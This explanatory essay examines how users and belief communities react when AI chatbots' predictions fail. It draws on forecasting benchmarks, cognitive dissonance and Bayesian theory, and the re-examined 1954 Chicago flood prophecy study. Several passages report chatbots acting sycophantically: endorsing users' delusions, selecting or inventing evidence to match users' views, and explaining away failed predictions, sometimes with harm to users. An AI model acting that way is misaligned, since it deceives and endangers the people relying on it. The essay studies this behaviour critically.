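# How belief communities respond when an AI oracle's predictions fail

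## AI systems as oracles and what it means for a prediction to fail

An AI oracle is an AI system whose predictions a person accepts and acts on largely without independent checking. Micky Small, a screenwriter in California, treated ChatGPT this way when it told her the day and place she would meet her soulmate. She went there and waited, but nobody came. The term describes how a person uses a system, so the same chatbot can be an oracle for one user and a search tool for another. A person who uses a system as an oracle defers to it, which means adopting its judgement in place of their own, as a patient does when taking a doctor's word for a prognosis.

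Since the 1950s, social psychologists and sociologists have studied religious groups whose prophecies failed. Their best-known claim is that believers may become more committed to their beliefs and seek converts because of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. Other researchers dispute that claim, and it is unclear whether people who rely on AI predictions behave similarly.

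In Fortune's *The GPT Oracle* (2026), the anthropologist Webb Keane and the AI researcher Ambuj Tewari develop a serious comparison between AI systems and ancient oracles. At Delphi, a priestess in a trance gave the god Apollo's answers to questions that ordinary judgement could not settle. Other traditions use chance: a person opens the Bible at random, or puts a finger on a 15-by-15 grid and counts out a verse of a Hindu scripture. Nobody can explain how the random step connects with the answer, and Keane and Tewari think this gives the answer authority, because it seems to come from something disinterested and beyond human limits. They see the same effect in chatbots, whose workings are opaque even to their designers. Opacity can hardly be the whole explanation, though, since most people cannot explain how a pocket calculator works either, and they trust it because its answers are right.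 People may trust an AI oracle because it is mysterious, because its past answers were right, or for both reasons, and a failed prediction does more damage to trust based on past accuracy than to trust based on mystery.

### What people ask AI systems to predict

Predictions mostly reach people inside advice. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave a partner or change jobs wants to know what will happen in either case. De Neufville (2026) observes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that every decision contains an implicit forecast. Practical advice is now the largest category of ChatGPT use, at 28.1% of requests in the OpenAI data reported by Rijo (2026) in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*. None of the usage figures separates predictions from other advice, so they indicate how many people could receive a prediction but not how many act on one.

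About half of U.S. adults used AI chatbots in February 2026, up from a third in 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026). *Americans and AI* (2026), Pew's full report on the same survey of 5,119 people, shows that 13% got news from chatbots and 10% used them for emotional support. Among adults under 30, about one in five turn to them for emotional support, as the scholar of religion Morgan Shipley notes in Fortune's *AI chatbots are quietly becoming spiritual advisers for millions, data shows* (2026).

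Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* analysed 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from 73,852 Americans who had agreed to share a year of their chats. Health was the biggest single subject, the main topic of one conversation in ten. Politics, government or law came up in 7.8%, more often because of the user's own taxes, benefits or legal position than because of public affairs.

The Rutgers data also give a rough idea of how much users defer to chatbots. Users asked for evidence in only 0.22% of political conversations and cited an outside source in only 0.36%. The true rate of checking must be higher, since people can look something up without telling the chatbot. Some users disputed an answer, and in 80% of those disputes they asserted a view they already held. Users may defer much more readily on questions where they have no opinion yet.

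Specialised AI systems make forecasts in the ordinary sense, with numbers and dates. In *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street*, the journalist Roberts (2026) compared one company's system with analysts' estimates of quarterly earnings, and the system did better 40 times out of 50. In politics, Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) lists probabilities from three AI forecasting companies alongside those from human experts.

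ChatGPT receives about 70 million enquiries about religion a week, 45% of them about Islam and 34% about Christianity, according to OpenAI figures in Evangelicals Now's *70 million religious questions put to ChatGPT each week* (2026). Many of these are presumably plain requests for information. OpenAI gave no breakdown for modern Pagan or witchcraft practice, as Tejeda y Moreno (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI's Religion Report But No Breakdown for Pagan Requests*, so we can learn little about divination from the total. Religion News Service's *How tarot readers are using AI* (2026) describes some tarot readers who have a chatbot interpret the cards. Fortune-telling without AI has a better baseline. A Pew survey reported by The Washington Times (2025) found that 20% of Americans consult astrology, tarot or fortune tellers mostly for fun, and 10% because they believe the insights are meaningful.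 If chatbot users divide in a similar way, most of those who ask for a horoscope have little belief to lose when it turns out wrong.

### How often AI forecasters are right

ForecastBench, a project of the Forecasting Research Institute, scores people and AI systems on questions whose answers nobody yet knows. On its scale, a forecaster who is always certain and always right scores 100, and one who answers 50% to everything scores 50 (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). The score is 100 × (1 − √B), where B is the Brier score, the average of (p − o)² over all questions. Here p is the probability that the forecaster gave to an event, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

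Superforecasters, people whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research identified as unusually accurate, score 68.9. The best specialised AI systems had reached 68.8 when Harford wrote. Ordinary people average 62.8, and general language models without special tuning score a little over 61. A forecaster can score 68.9 and still get about one prediction in nine wrong, for example by giving every expected event a probability of 89% and being right 89% of the time.

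In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' work, disagreed in *Not So Fast*. It objected that the human scores date from 2024, when the superforecasters worked largely alone and seldom revised their answers, and that the institute has to extrapolate from those scores to today's questions. Good Judgment also suspects the AI systems of copying prices from prediction markets, where people bet on events. ForecastBench supplies the current market price with some questions, and an earlier model's forecasts had correlated 0.994 with those prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that no entrant, including the superforecasters, clearly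 beat the price supplied with the question. The copying objection is serious for anyone judging how well a machine reasons, but it matters less to someone deciding whether to rely on its forecast, because a forecast copied from an accurate price is also accurate.

The forecasting site Metaculus runs tournaments in which professionals and bots answer the same new questions, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter, so the complaint about old human scores does not apply to them. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 1 December 2026) reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question in the summer 2026 round, a difference well within chance (p = 0.935). The gap had been 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still finished above every individual bot.

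These are mostly purpose-built systems, and few people consult them. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) puts general chatbots about six months behind the purpose-built systems and expects chatbots to match top humans by the end of the year. Alexander also says that AI forecasters, like human ones, have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI itself, and that the AI systems the Forecasting Research Institute tested about a year earlier did significantly worse on conditional questions (if this happens, how likely is that?) than on ordinary ones.

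So it can be reasonable to defer to an AI forecaster. A person of ordinary skill who adopts the judgement of a system scoring 68.8 will, on average, end up closer to the truth. It is much less certain how far this extends to private life. The tournaments test predictions about public events, not about whether a user's marriage will last, and they use resolution criteria, which state in advance what will count as a prediction coming true or failing. Personal questions also tend to be conditional ("if I leave, will I be happier?"), a form that gave AI systems trouble. A chatbot's success in predicting elections gives a user some reason to trust it on the next election, but less reason to trust it about a soulmate.

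### What can happen after a miss

Disconfirmation is the moment when events clearly contradict a prediction. How clearly they can do so depends on the prediction. A promise that a particular person will be at a particular place at sunset clearly fails if that person isn't there. One dry day doesn't contradict a forecast of a 70% chance of rain, because the forecast allows for dry days three times in ten. Only a long run of such forecasts can show whether they were calibrated, meaning that it rained about 70% of the time.

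Other predictions fail only in part. KQED's *AI Prophets and Spiritual Delusions* describes a Missouri man who became convinced, through conversations with ChatGPT, that an approaching storm was apocalyptic, and drove off to save people he knew. The storm came and there was a flood, but the world did not end. His car turned up months later, but he was never found. Someone who shared his belief could have counted the prediction as either right or wrong. A prediction can also cause the event it describes. A user who is told that a relationship is doomed may withdraw from it, and the resulting break-up will look like a success for the oracle.

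A believer can keep or drop three separate things: the forecast, the source and the worldview. Suppose a weather app forecasts a dry Saturday, a family plans a garden party around it, and it rains. The rain proves the forecast wrong. It also counts somewhat against the source, which is the app, but hardly at all against the worldview, which is the family's belief that meteorologists can predict the weather several days ahead. The family might well switch to another app, dropping the source but keeping the worldview. A disappointed ChatGPT user can likewise switch to a rival chatbot and still believe that AI predicts the future better than people do.

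One possible response for the family is *updating*, which means lowering belief in the forecast, and trust in its source, in line with the evidence. How far trust should fall depends on how much the family trusted the app beforehand. If the family was 90% sure that the app was right nine times in ten, and gave a 10% chance that it was no better than a coin toss, then by Bayes' rule its 90% confidence should fall to 64% after one miss and to 26% after a second in a row. Keeping a good deal of trust after a single failure can therefore be correct.

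*Doubling down* is holding a belief at least as firmly after events have contradicted it. The family would double down if it planned its next party around the app at least as confidently as before. *Reinterpretation* is deciding after the event that the prediction came true in another sense or at another time, or that something averted what was predicted. The family might say that the morning was dry, or that the app must have meant the next town. *Proselytizing* is trying to win others over, as the family would by urging its wet guests to install the app. People recommend apps all the time, so a recommendation alone doesn't show that the failure prompted it. Whether such efforts increase after a failure is disputed. *Leaving* is no longer consulting the source or, where a group has formed around it, quitting the group. Leaving is not always wise, since abandoning an accurate forecaster after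 one miss is an overreaction.

These responses overlap. Reinterpretation often makes doubling down possible, and a person may immediately give up the forecast but double down on its source. A report that a believer "kept the faith" is hard to interpret without knowing which belief they kept.

### How far the comparison with prophetic groups holds

Much of the evidence on failed prophecy comes from small religious groups. An AI oracle resembles a prophet in some respects. Both answer questions that people cannot easily settle themselves, and both can sound entirely sure. Miles Klee, who has covered AI and spirituality for Rolling Stone, told KQED that users caught up in spiritual delusions see chatbots as objectively correct and as a source of all possible knowledge. Researchers at the policy institute RAND analysed 43 cases of AI-linked delusion, and in some of them users believed they were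 in contact with the universe or a higher power (*Are AI Companies Actually Ready to Play God?*, 2025). People may also stake something, such as a journey or a marriage, on a prediction from either a prophet or an AI, and then have to live with that choice.

Chatbots resemble prophets less in how they deliver predictions. A prophetic group typically has one large prediction with a date that every member knows, whereas a chatbot makes many predictions in private, most of them trivial and a few momentous. The user may overlook one failure among a hundred pieces of advice that worked out, so the chatbot could escape blame it deserves. But an attentive user could also have a record long enough to judge the chatbot by, which followers of a prophet rarely have.

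A chatbot user can also ask what went wrong as soon as a prediction fails, and get an answer in seconds. Members of a group may wait hours or days for their leader to explain the failure, and may have to invent an explanation themselves. If the chatbot is sycophantic, meaning that it tends to tell users what they want to hear, it may offer a reinterpretation that the user would never have thought of alone. An honest answer could equally lead the user to accept immediately that the prediction was wrong.

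Two people who ask the same AI system about their futures will also get different predictions with different dates, so there is no single moment when all users see a prediction fail, and other users don't see when one person's prediction fails. When a public prophecy fails, believers at least know that the others saw it fail too.

The largest difference may be that AI has no congregation. Shipley observes in Fortune that it has no collective creed or membership either, although he does not think this rules out a new kind of religious movement. RAND notes that trust in religion has depended on clergy, texts and communities. A lone chatbot user has none of these to support a belief after a prediction fails, or to question it beforehand. Some users do come close to sharing a prophecy. Klee described users of a website about teleporting the mind who treat chatbots as guides and seem to expect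 a great awakening once everyone has fused spiritually with a bot. Another woman, who said that ChatGPT and Claude called her "the Oracle", drew hundreds of thousands of TikTok viewers a day, but many of them came to watch a spectacle. Proselytizing also seems harder, because a friend persuaded to consult the same chatbot will have a separate conversation and may get a different prediction.

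## What theories of belief predict after a failed prediction

The lack of a congregation matters because, in the best-known theory of failed prophecy, believers become more convinced after a failure only if they have fellow believers around them. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter proposed this in *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), a book about a Chicago group that was awaiting a flood. Two other theories do not include this condition. In one, believers weigh evidence, and in the other, they hold a belief for what it gives them.

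### Cognitive dissonance

In Festinger's theory, a cognition is anything a person believes or knows, including about their own behaviour. Most pairs of cognitions are unrelated. When two related cognitions conflict, the person feels discomfort and wants to change something to relieve it. The pressure to change grows with the conflict, as *Cognitive Dissonance Theory* explains.

Suppose a chatbot tells a woman that a job in another city will come through by 1 June, and she gives up her flat. On 2 June she knows that no job has come, and that she gave up the flat because she expected one. Admitting that the chatbot was wrong would mean that she lost her home for nothing, which conflicts with her view of herself as sensible. She can't get the flat back, but she can decide that the job is only late, which fits everything she knows. She can also persuade a friend that it is coming. The friend's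 agreement is one more cognition that supports the belief, which is why the theory predicts that believers will proselytize after a failed prediction, when one might expect them to keep quiet out of embarrassment.

Festinger, Riecken and Schachter named five conditions for this response, in an opening passage that the blog post *A man with a conviction is a hard man to change* (2016) reprints:

1. The person holds the belief with deep conviction, and it affects what they do.
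2. They have acted on it in a way that is hard to undo.
3. The belief is specific enough for events to refute it.
4. Events do refute it, undeniably, and the person recognises this.
5. The person has social support.

Conviction and commitment make people hold on to a belief, but a specific prediction that undeniably fails puts pressure on them to drop it. Whether they keep the belief then depends on social support. The three psychologists thought it unlikely that an isolated believer could hold out, so the theory predicts that someone alone will give the belief up, which is the opposite of its famous result. The support has to be available after the disconfirmation, according to the book's short list of conditions, excerpted by a reader on Bookmate. A believer who waits with friends but faces the failure alone therefore doesn't meet the condition.

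Defenders of the theory stress that its prediction is limited. In QOSHE's *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), Cindy Harmon-Jones and a co-author point out that the original theory does not say belief always intensifies or stays intense forever. They were responding to critics who cited the Chicago group's eventual break-up and a 2024 replication that confirmed only one of two predictions. The reply is fair, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a researcher who checks the theory's conditions for stronger belief only after seeing how believers responded can usually find one that was not met.

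### Whether chatbot users meet the conditions

Conviction varies widely among chatbot users. At the extreme, *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) cites almost 300 cases, collected by the Human Line Project, in which long conversations left users highly confident of outlandish beliefs.

Some lone users also commit themselves as heavily as members of a sect, though most people commit far less. Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe, took more ketamine and cut ties with his family on a chatbot's advice. Psychologists later revised dissonance theory to require that the person acted by choice. FORRT's *Cognitive Dissonance* traces this revision to Jack Brehm and Arthur Cohen in 1962. A lone user easily meets this requirement, perhaps more easily than a group member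 who feels pressure to sell a house because friends are selling theirs.

Many beliefs that people form with chatbots aren't specific enough for a failed prediction to refute. Torres's belief that he lived in a false universe, for example, didn't depend on anything happening by a certain date. The prediction that Micky Small would meet a soulmate could be refuted because it gave a day and a place. The user must also recognise the failure, and that recognition may last only a few minutes if the chatbot then explains the failure away. Members of an online group would first have to adopt the same forecast, for instance because a popular member posted it.

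A lone user has social support only if a chatbot counts as company. Chatbots do often agree with their users. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) analysed chat logs from people with delusional beliefs and found that the chatbots endorsed a delusion in 28.6% of their messages and the users in 15.3% of theirs. A statistical model in which each side influenced the other fitted the logs much better than one in which the chatbot had no influence on the user. These percentages don't apply to ordinary users, and they cover whole conversations, not the hours after a failed prediction.

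Many people in that sample thought the chatbot was sentient, and for them its agreement may work much as a friend's would. This support is likely to be fragile, because the chatbot also made the failed prediction. A user who loses faith in the chatbot loses its support at the same moment, whereas a member of a prophetic group who loses faith in the prophet can still turn to the other members.

Members of an online group can find people who agree with them at any hour, but they can also leave the group more easily than they could avoid their neighbours. If they share a dated forecast and have risked something on it, dissonance theory predicts that they will become more committed and recruit others when it fails. It predicts that a lone user will give up the belief, unless talking to the chatbot can substitute for the company of other believers.

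### The Bayesian account

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which evidence should change a belief, and it is easiest to apply to odds. Suppose a user trusts an AI oracle as much as the family trusted its weather app, with odds of 9 to 1 that it is reliable (right in 90% of its confident forecasts) rather than no better than a coin flip. A reliable oracle gets 10% of its confident forecasts wrong and a coin flip gets 50% wrong, so each miss divides the odds by five. The first miss lowers them to 1.8 to 1, a confidence of 64%.

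| What happens | Chance if the oracle is reliable | Chance if it is a coin flip | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A confident forecast fails | 10% | 50% | 64% |
| The next confident forecast fails too | 10% | 50% | 26% |
| A confident forecast fails, and the user accepts an excuse that is equally likely either way | Equal | Equal | 90% |
| A forecast given at 60% fails | 40% | 50% | 88% |

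The failed 60% forecast lowers the user's confidence only slightly, because a reliable oracle gets four in ten such forecasts wrong and a coin flip gets five in ten wrong. Ten such misses in a row would be needed to bring the user's confidence below half. An oracle that hedges every forecast is hard to discredit, but it also earns trust slowly, because a correct forecast at 60% multiplies the odds that it is reliable by only 1.2, compared with 1.8 for a correct forecast at 90%.

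Suppose a rail strike kept the promised soulmate at home. The strike was equally likely whether the oracle was reliable or no better than a coin flip, and it would have prevented the meeting in either case. A user who knows about the strike therefore learns nothing about the oracle from the miss and rightly stays 90% confident that the oracle is reliable. But if the chatbot merely suggests that something must have held the soulmate up, and would say so after any miss whether or not it was reliable, its explanation is no evidence in its favour. The user's confidence should still drop to about 64%.

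### When rescue hypotheses are reasonable

The strike is a rescue hypothesis, an added assumption that explains a failed prediction without blaming the source. Scientists use rescue hypotheses too. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, Le Verrier and Adams kept the theory and assumed an unknown planet, and a year later astronomers found Neptune. Le Verrier later proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, but Vulcan does not exist. Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, uses both cases to argue that holding on to a belief against contrary evidence can be rational, even when the rescue hypothesis later proves wrong.

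The argument starts from the fact that a prediction rarely follows from one belief alone. Suppose a user believes that AI can foresee people's lives (call this h) and that one particular chatbot is good at it (a). The prediction depends on both, so its failure shows only that h and a are not both true. If the failure has no other bearing on h, then

P(h | miss) = P(h) × (1 − P(a | h)) / (1 − P(a | h) × P(h)),

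where P(a | h) is the probability of a if h is true. Let the user be 90% sure of h and, independently, 50% sure of the chatbot. Belief in h then falls only to 82%, while belief in the chatbot collapses from 50% to 9%. A user who had been 95% sure of the chatbot could shift much less of the blame onto it, and belief in h would fall to 31%. Switching to another chatbot while keeping faith in AI prophecy can thus be a sound inference, because the shakier belief should take most of the blame.

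This kind of rescue can't stay sound indefinitely. If the user moves on to a second chatbot, again trusts it at 50%, and it fails too, the odds on h halve again. Over four such failures, belief in h falls from 90% to 82%, 69%, 53% and then 36%. Poth and Dolega (2022) argue in *Bayesian Belief Protection* that a rescue can save the central belief from refutation, but the belief must still lose some probability each time.

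Poth and Dolega take from the philosopher Michael Strevens a distinction between "glorious" and "desperate" rescues of a theory. Proposing Neptune to save Newton's theory was a glorious rescue, because the theory had a far better record than the assumption that there were only seven planets, and astronomers could look for the new planet. A rescue is desperate when someone rejects a better-supported assumption to save a belief with a poor record. Poth and Dolega admit that it often takes a long time to tell which kind a rescue is. It may take less time with excuses for an oracle. If a mishap such as a strike spoils one forecast in 20, three independent mishaps in a row should occur once in 8,000 times, whereas an oracle no better than a coin flip would get three forecasts wrong in a row once in eight. A user who has accepted three such excuses without checking them has chosen by far the less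 likely explanation.

People may be prone to explain away failed predictions because they dislike chance as an explanation. Gershman reviews evidence that children and adults tend to look for a hidden cause behind a surprising event. Someone with that habit will find "something blocked it" a more natural explanation than "good forecasters miss one in ten".

People take account of interference when they know about it. Gershman describes an experiment by Dorfman and colleagues in which participants looked for gold in two mines. Some knew that a bandit sometimes swapped a mine's contents for rocks, and others that a tycoon sometimes swapped them for gold. Participants who knew about the tycoon learned more from finding rocks than those who knew about the bandit, as Bayes' rule requires, although overall participants still gave good news too much weight.

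A failed prediction is harder to learn from when the oracle also selects the evidence. Chandra and colleagues simulated an ideal Bayesian user who starts undecided between a true claim and a false one and talks to a chatbot for 100 rounds. In each round the user states an opinion and the chatbot reports a piece of evidence. An impartial chatbot picks the evidence at random from what it has found, while a sycophantic one picks, or invents, whatever best supports the user's opinion. With an impartial chatbot, the user almost never became 99% sure of the false claim. With a chatbot that was sycophantic in every reply, this happened in half of the conversations, and sycophancy in one reply out of ten was enough to raise the rate. Stopping the chatbot from inventing evidence reduced the problem but did not remove it, since selected true facts can also mislead. Telling the user about the sycophancy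 also helped only partly.

No prediction fails in this simulation, but its numbers allow a rough comparison. Each message carries evidence of 1.5 to 1. A miss on a confident forecast counts 5 to 1 against the oracle. About four reassuring messages at 1.5 to 1 each would cancel that miss for a user who took them at face value, and a chatbot can produce four in a minute.

### The demand for beliefs

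People may also believe something because they benefit from believing it. Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2012), in *The Economics of Faith*, call this a "demand for beliefs". They modelled it with followers of the radio preacher Harold Camping in mind, and ran a field experiment with them. Camping had predicted that the Rapture would happen on 21 May 2011.

In the model, each person has a private estimate of the chance that the world will carry on. They choose what to believe, and that belief determines how much money they save. Only full believers receive a spiritual reward if the Rapture comes, but they save no money, so they are worse off if the world carries on. Moving only partway toward full belief would distort a person's saving without earning the reward, so everyone either keeps their private estimate or becomes certain that the Rapture will come.

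The jump from a private estimate to certainty can be large. Suppose a person has one unit of money, the value of spending any sum is its square root, and the spiritual reward is worth 0.5. Anyone who privately puts the chance of an ordinary 22 May at 63% or less will then choose to be certain of the Rapture. Some people therefore become certain of an event they had thought less likely than not. If belief costs more, those near the cutoff return to their private estimates and the rest don't change their beliefs.

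The model covers only the period before the predicted date, so it has to be extended to predict what happens afterwards. On that extension, a person should keep the belief for as long as it brings the reward. If the reward depends on an event on 21 May, it is gone on 22 May. Users of an AI oracle often get other rewards from believing, such as hope, attention or a sense of destiny, and a chatbot can keep supplying these after the prediction fails. Such a user might give up the forecast but keep believing in the oracle. Someone who consults the oracle only for useful forecasts has no such reason to keep believing in it.

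It is doubtful that people can freely choose their beliefs. Most could not make themselves believe that Friday is Tuesday, however large the reward. In the model, people also calculate how much they would lose by believing from the same estimate they are about to abandon. Augenblick and colleagues accept that faith can have other origins, including dissonance and trust in an authority. They think choice fits their case because the prophecy was new, most Christian authorities disputed it, and its followers formed an unusually loose group. That looseness counts against the idea that total conviction needs a congregation, though dissonance theory requires the company of other believers only after the prediction fails.

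### How to tell the accounts apart

All three accounts are consistent with a believer still trusting an oracle after one failed prediction, so continued trust alone is weak evidence for any of them. They differ on what should raise or lower that trust.

| | Cognitive dissonance | Bayesian updating | Demand for beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the oracle after a clear miss | Holds or rises if all five conditions hold | Falls, or stays level if there is good evidence for an excuse | Holds while believing still brings the reward |
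| Large sacrifices already made | Strengthen belief | Make no difference | Make no difference |
| Higher cost of believing from now on | No clear prediction | Makes no difference | Drives out believers near the dividing line |
| Being alone | Belief collapses | Makes no difference, unless others have information | Makes no difference, unless company was the reward |
| Proselytizing | Increases | Does not increase | Increases only if converts add to the reward |

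Comparing believers who made different sacrifices is a good way to test these theories. People who gave up more were probably surer to begin with, so a fair comparison needs believers who were equally confident the day before the prediction failed. The comparison also can't distinguish dissonance theory from the demand account if people value a belief because it spares them regret. A large sacrifice then makes the belief more valuable, so both theories make the same prediction.

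A rise in confidence after a failed prediction would be the strongest evidence against the Bayesian account. Mandelbaum (2018) argues in *Troubles with Bayesianism* that a Bayesian who accepts evidence against a belief cannot become more confident in it, whatever their starting beliefs. Mandelbaum attributes such rises to the normal working of a "psychological immune system" that protects beliefs people identify with.

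One of Mandelbaum's examples is August Petermann, a famous geographer who insisted that there was open sea around the North Pole. After a British expedition that set out in 1875 met solid ice, Petermann lobbied for another voyage and won American backing for the *Jeannette* expedition, which ended in disaster. Petermann was certainly proselytizing, but may not have grown more confident or seen the ice as evidence against the theory. The British ships had sailed past Greenland and the *Jeannette* went through the Bering Strait, so a believer could blame the British route. A chatbot user who thinks that true oracles test their followers with false dates could even take a failed prediction as confirmation. Researchers therefore need to ask believers beforehand what a failure would mean to them.

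Other tests don't depend on a rise. In *The Fake News Effect* (2020), a source gives people an answer that they may like or dislike but that contains no information about whether the source is truthful. A Bayesian's trust in the source should not change, while motivated reasoners trust it more when they like the answer. The experiment found motivated reasoning, and so did a replication a year later with new participants. A researcher could run the same test on users of an AI oracle whose prediction has just failed, to see whether a forecast they like restores their trust.

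Another test is to vary the order in which people receive information. Little and Nunnari (2025) base their experiments in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* on the principle that a Bayesian reaches the same final belief regardless of that order. Researchers could tell half of an oracle's users about a technical fault before they see the forecast fail, and tell the other half afterwards. If the second group ends up trusting the oracle more than the first, they are probably using the fault as an excuse.

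## The 1954 Chicago flood prophecy and its re-examination

The psychologists Festinger, Riecken and Schachter were already studying failed prophecies when they read in a newspaper that a woman near Chicago expected a great flood on 21 December 1954. Her group gave them a chance to observe believers before and after a prophecy failed. Their book, *When Prophecy Fails*, became the standard evidence that such believers grow more committed and seek converts. In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025), the independent scholar Thomas Kelly argues that the book's central claims are false. His main evidence is the psychologists' own notes, from a box of Festinger's papers that a University of Michigan library had recently unsealed.

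### What the psychologists reported

Dorothy Martin, whom the book calls Marian Keech, was a housewife in Oak Park, Illinois. She practised automatic writing, letting her hand write and taking the words to be messages from beings in space, one of whom she believed was Jesus. According to the messages, a flood would devastate much of North America, but flying saucers would rescue her followers first. Her most important followers were Charles Laughead, a doctor at Michigan State University's student health centre, and his wife Lillian, who ran a UFO discussion group in East Lansing. Some believers gave up jobs or possessions. Charles Laughead lost his post shortly before the flood date, after trying to convert student patients.

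The three psychologists and several paid observers joined the group, posing as believers. According to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* (2025), they made up about a third of its members.

According to the psychologists, the group briefly sought publicity in late summer, when Laughead sent two statements to editors, and then became secretive. The disappointments began on 17 December, when a caller calling himself "Captain Video", probably a prankster, told Martin that a saucer would land in her garden at four that afternoon. The group waited until half past five and later agreed that the episode had been a practice session. Another pickup, promised for half past one that night, also failed to happen.

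The group then expected a visitor to come at midnight on 20 December and lead them to a saucer. They learned a password, carried stamped envelopes as passports and removed all the metal from their clothes. When one clock passed midnight, they decided to go by another that was ten minutes slower. It struck midnight too, and nobody came. At about four in the morning Martin began to cry. At a quarter to five she wrote down a message, later known as the Christmas message, that the little group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood.

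The Christmas message was a rescue hypothesis that nobody could check, because there would be no visible difference between God cancelling a flood and no flood having been due. The psychologists reported that the group, which had turned away most reporters, began telephoning them. It announced that it would sing carols on Christmas Eve and that spacemen might land. About 200 spectators came, but no spacemen landed. The calls to the press were the psychologists' main evidence that failure had led to proselytizing. They wrote that the faith of Martin and the Laugheads remained "firm, unshaken and lasting", and they blamed the group's end on its legal troubles.

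*When Prophecy Fails* reported that several people drifted away as the saucers failed to come. Of the 33 people who attended meetings in East Lansing, it classed eight as heavily committed, seven as somewhat doubtful and 18 as hardly members. Kelly counts the departures against the book, but they fit its theory, which predicts stronger belief only in committed people who have the support of other believers. The complaint is fairer against Festinger's next book, *A Theory of Cognitive Dissonance* (1957), which described a group of 25 to 30 people who "believed completely" in Martin's messages and barely mentioned the doubters.

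### The kinds of evidence behind the re-examination

Kelly's claims rest on different kinds of sources. The researchers' private notes deserve the most trust where they count against the book, since the researchers had no reason to damage their own study. Silence in later writings is weaker evidence, because people can still believe something they no longer mention.

| Claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|
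| The group recruited well before 21 December | Researchers' notes, Martin's written messages and magazines from 1954 |
| The researchers influenced events | Researchers' notes |
| Martin retreated from the prediction | Printed interviews, then silence in her later books |
| The Laugheads stopped promoting it | One printed remark, then silence |
| The other followers lost their belief | A few notes from December and January, then silence |

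### Recruiting before the flood date

The psychologists' argument that recruiting increased after the failure depends on the group having recruited little before it. Kelly, however, finds recruiting from the spring onwards. In April 1954 Martin wrote down a message instructing her to look for followers, or "little fishes", and in May another urged her to "spread the news, tell the story". That month Laughead published a similar message in the magazine *Roundhouse*. An unnamed friend, almost certainly Martin, had received this message, which called for gathering people as often as possible to hear about the saucers.

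*When Prophecy Fails* says that apparently none of the more than fifty recipients of Laughead's August statement had published it or asked to know more. This is the book's clearest error, since *Roundhouse* printed that statement in September and the second one in October. The August statement also announced a forthcoming book of Martin's teachings, and according to the researchers' notes, Laughead was trying to win over a possible publisher. Kelly told The Debrief that the publisher was an early reason for suspicion, because he appears in *When Prophecy Fails* just after a chapter on how rarely the group proselytized.

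Martin also tried to win over local teenagers. She complained to the observers that the police were watching her because of this, and in the same conversation said her job until the cataclysm was to gather recruits, though according to the notes her own word was closer to "initiates". Chicago magazine reports that she faced charges of contributing to the delinquency of minors after police found that some neighbourhood children had trouble sleeping once she talked to them about space travel. Festinger and Schachter watched Laughead and others tell five boys that they were among only 144,000 people who would be saved, and in their notes called this "a vigorous attempt to sell those kids".

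The notes from the last few days before the flood date are weaker evidence against the theory than they seem. On 18 December Riecken wrote that newspaper publicity had led to "a great deal of proselytizing", and the next day's notes describe Martin handing callers over to assistants. But the saucers had already failed to arrive on 17 December, so a defender of the theory can say that the proselytizing was the response it predicts to that earlier failure.

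Kelly objects that the psychologists moved the starting point to suit their data, and two visits to Martin's house support the objection. In early December, a cemetery plot salesman came to the house, and Martin and a follower spent more than an hour explaining the prophecy to him. On 18 December, an air force sergeant visited and heard about it for an hour and a half. The psychologists placed the first visit in the period of little proselytizing but used the second as an example of the group's now intense proselytizing.

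The group did change how it treated reporters. Kelly suggests that before the date its members were busy preparing to leave the planet and did not want to talk to newspapers that mocked them, while afterwards they wanted their own version in print. If so, the calls were meant to limit the embarrassment, though they may also have been meant to convert readers. Marsh Ray, an observer who first visited on Christmas Day, saw no sign of recruitment. Nobody has a count of recruiting attempts before and after the failure, so they may have risen for a few days. Even so, the book's picture of a secretive group that suddenly turned to recruiting is wrong.

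### "Brother Henry" and the other observers

Riecken's notes show that he had considerable influence on the group, although the psychologists described themselves as observers who tried to influence it as little as possible. In November Martin introduced him to the others as "Brother Henry" and asked whether he had a message for them. In December she told him he was God's favourite son. He claimed to belong to two spiritual brotherhoods, and wrote that he could have taken over the movement if he had brought it any message at all.

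Kelly reconstructs the night of the failure from notes by Riecken and Festinger. Martin first produced a message meant to explain why nobody had come. Riecken mocked it ("pretty dense all right"), pressed the others to admit that the prophecy had failed, and walked out. Laughead followed him outside, where Riecken said that he was struggling with his faith and asked Laughead for help. Inside, Martin wept and warned that dark forces were trying to break up the group.

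Laughead answered Riecken with a long speech, saying "I've cut every bridge" and "I can't afford to doubt." Riecken thanked him, went back into the house looking ecstatic and announced that his doubts were gone. Festinger noted that Martin "brightened up fantastically" and began to write the Christmas message.

Kelly concludes that Riecken drove Martin's despair, Laughead's speech and the Christmas message. The order of events is well documented, but it doesn't fully support this conclusion. Martin had already offered one explanation before Riecken walked out, so she would probably have looked for another without him. Riecken, whom she took for a divine messenger, helped discredit the first explanation by mocking it, and gave her his approval by returning just before she wrote the second. Kelly also writes in the abstract that Riecken admitted he had "precipitated" the climactic events of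 the study. In the notes, Riecken says he precipitated "quite a scene inside of the house", which is a smaller admission.

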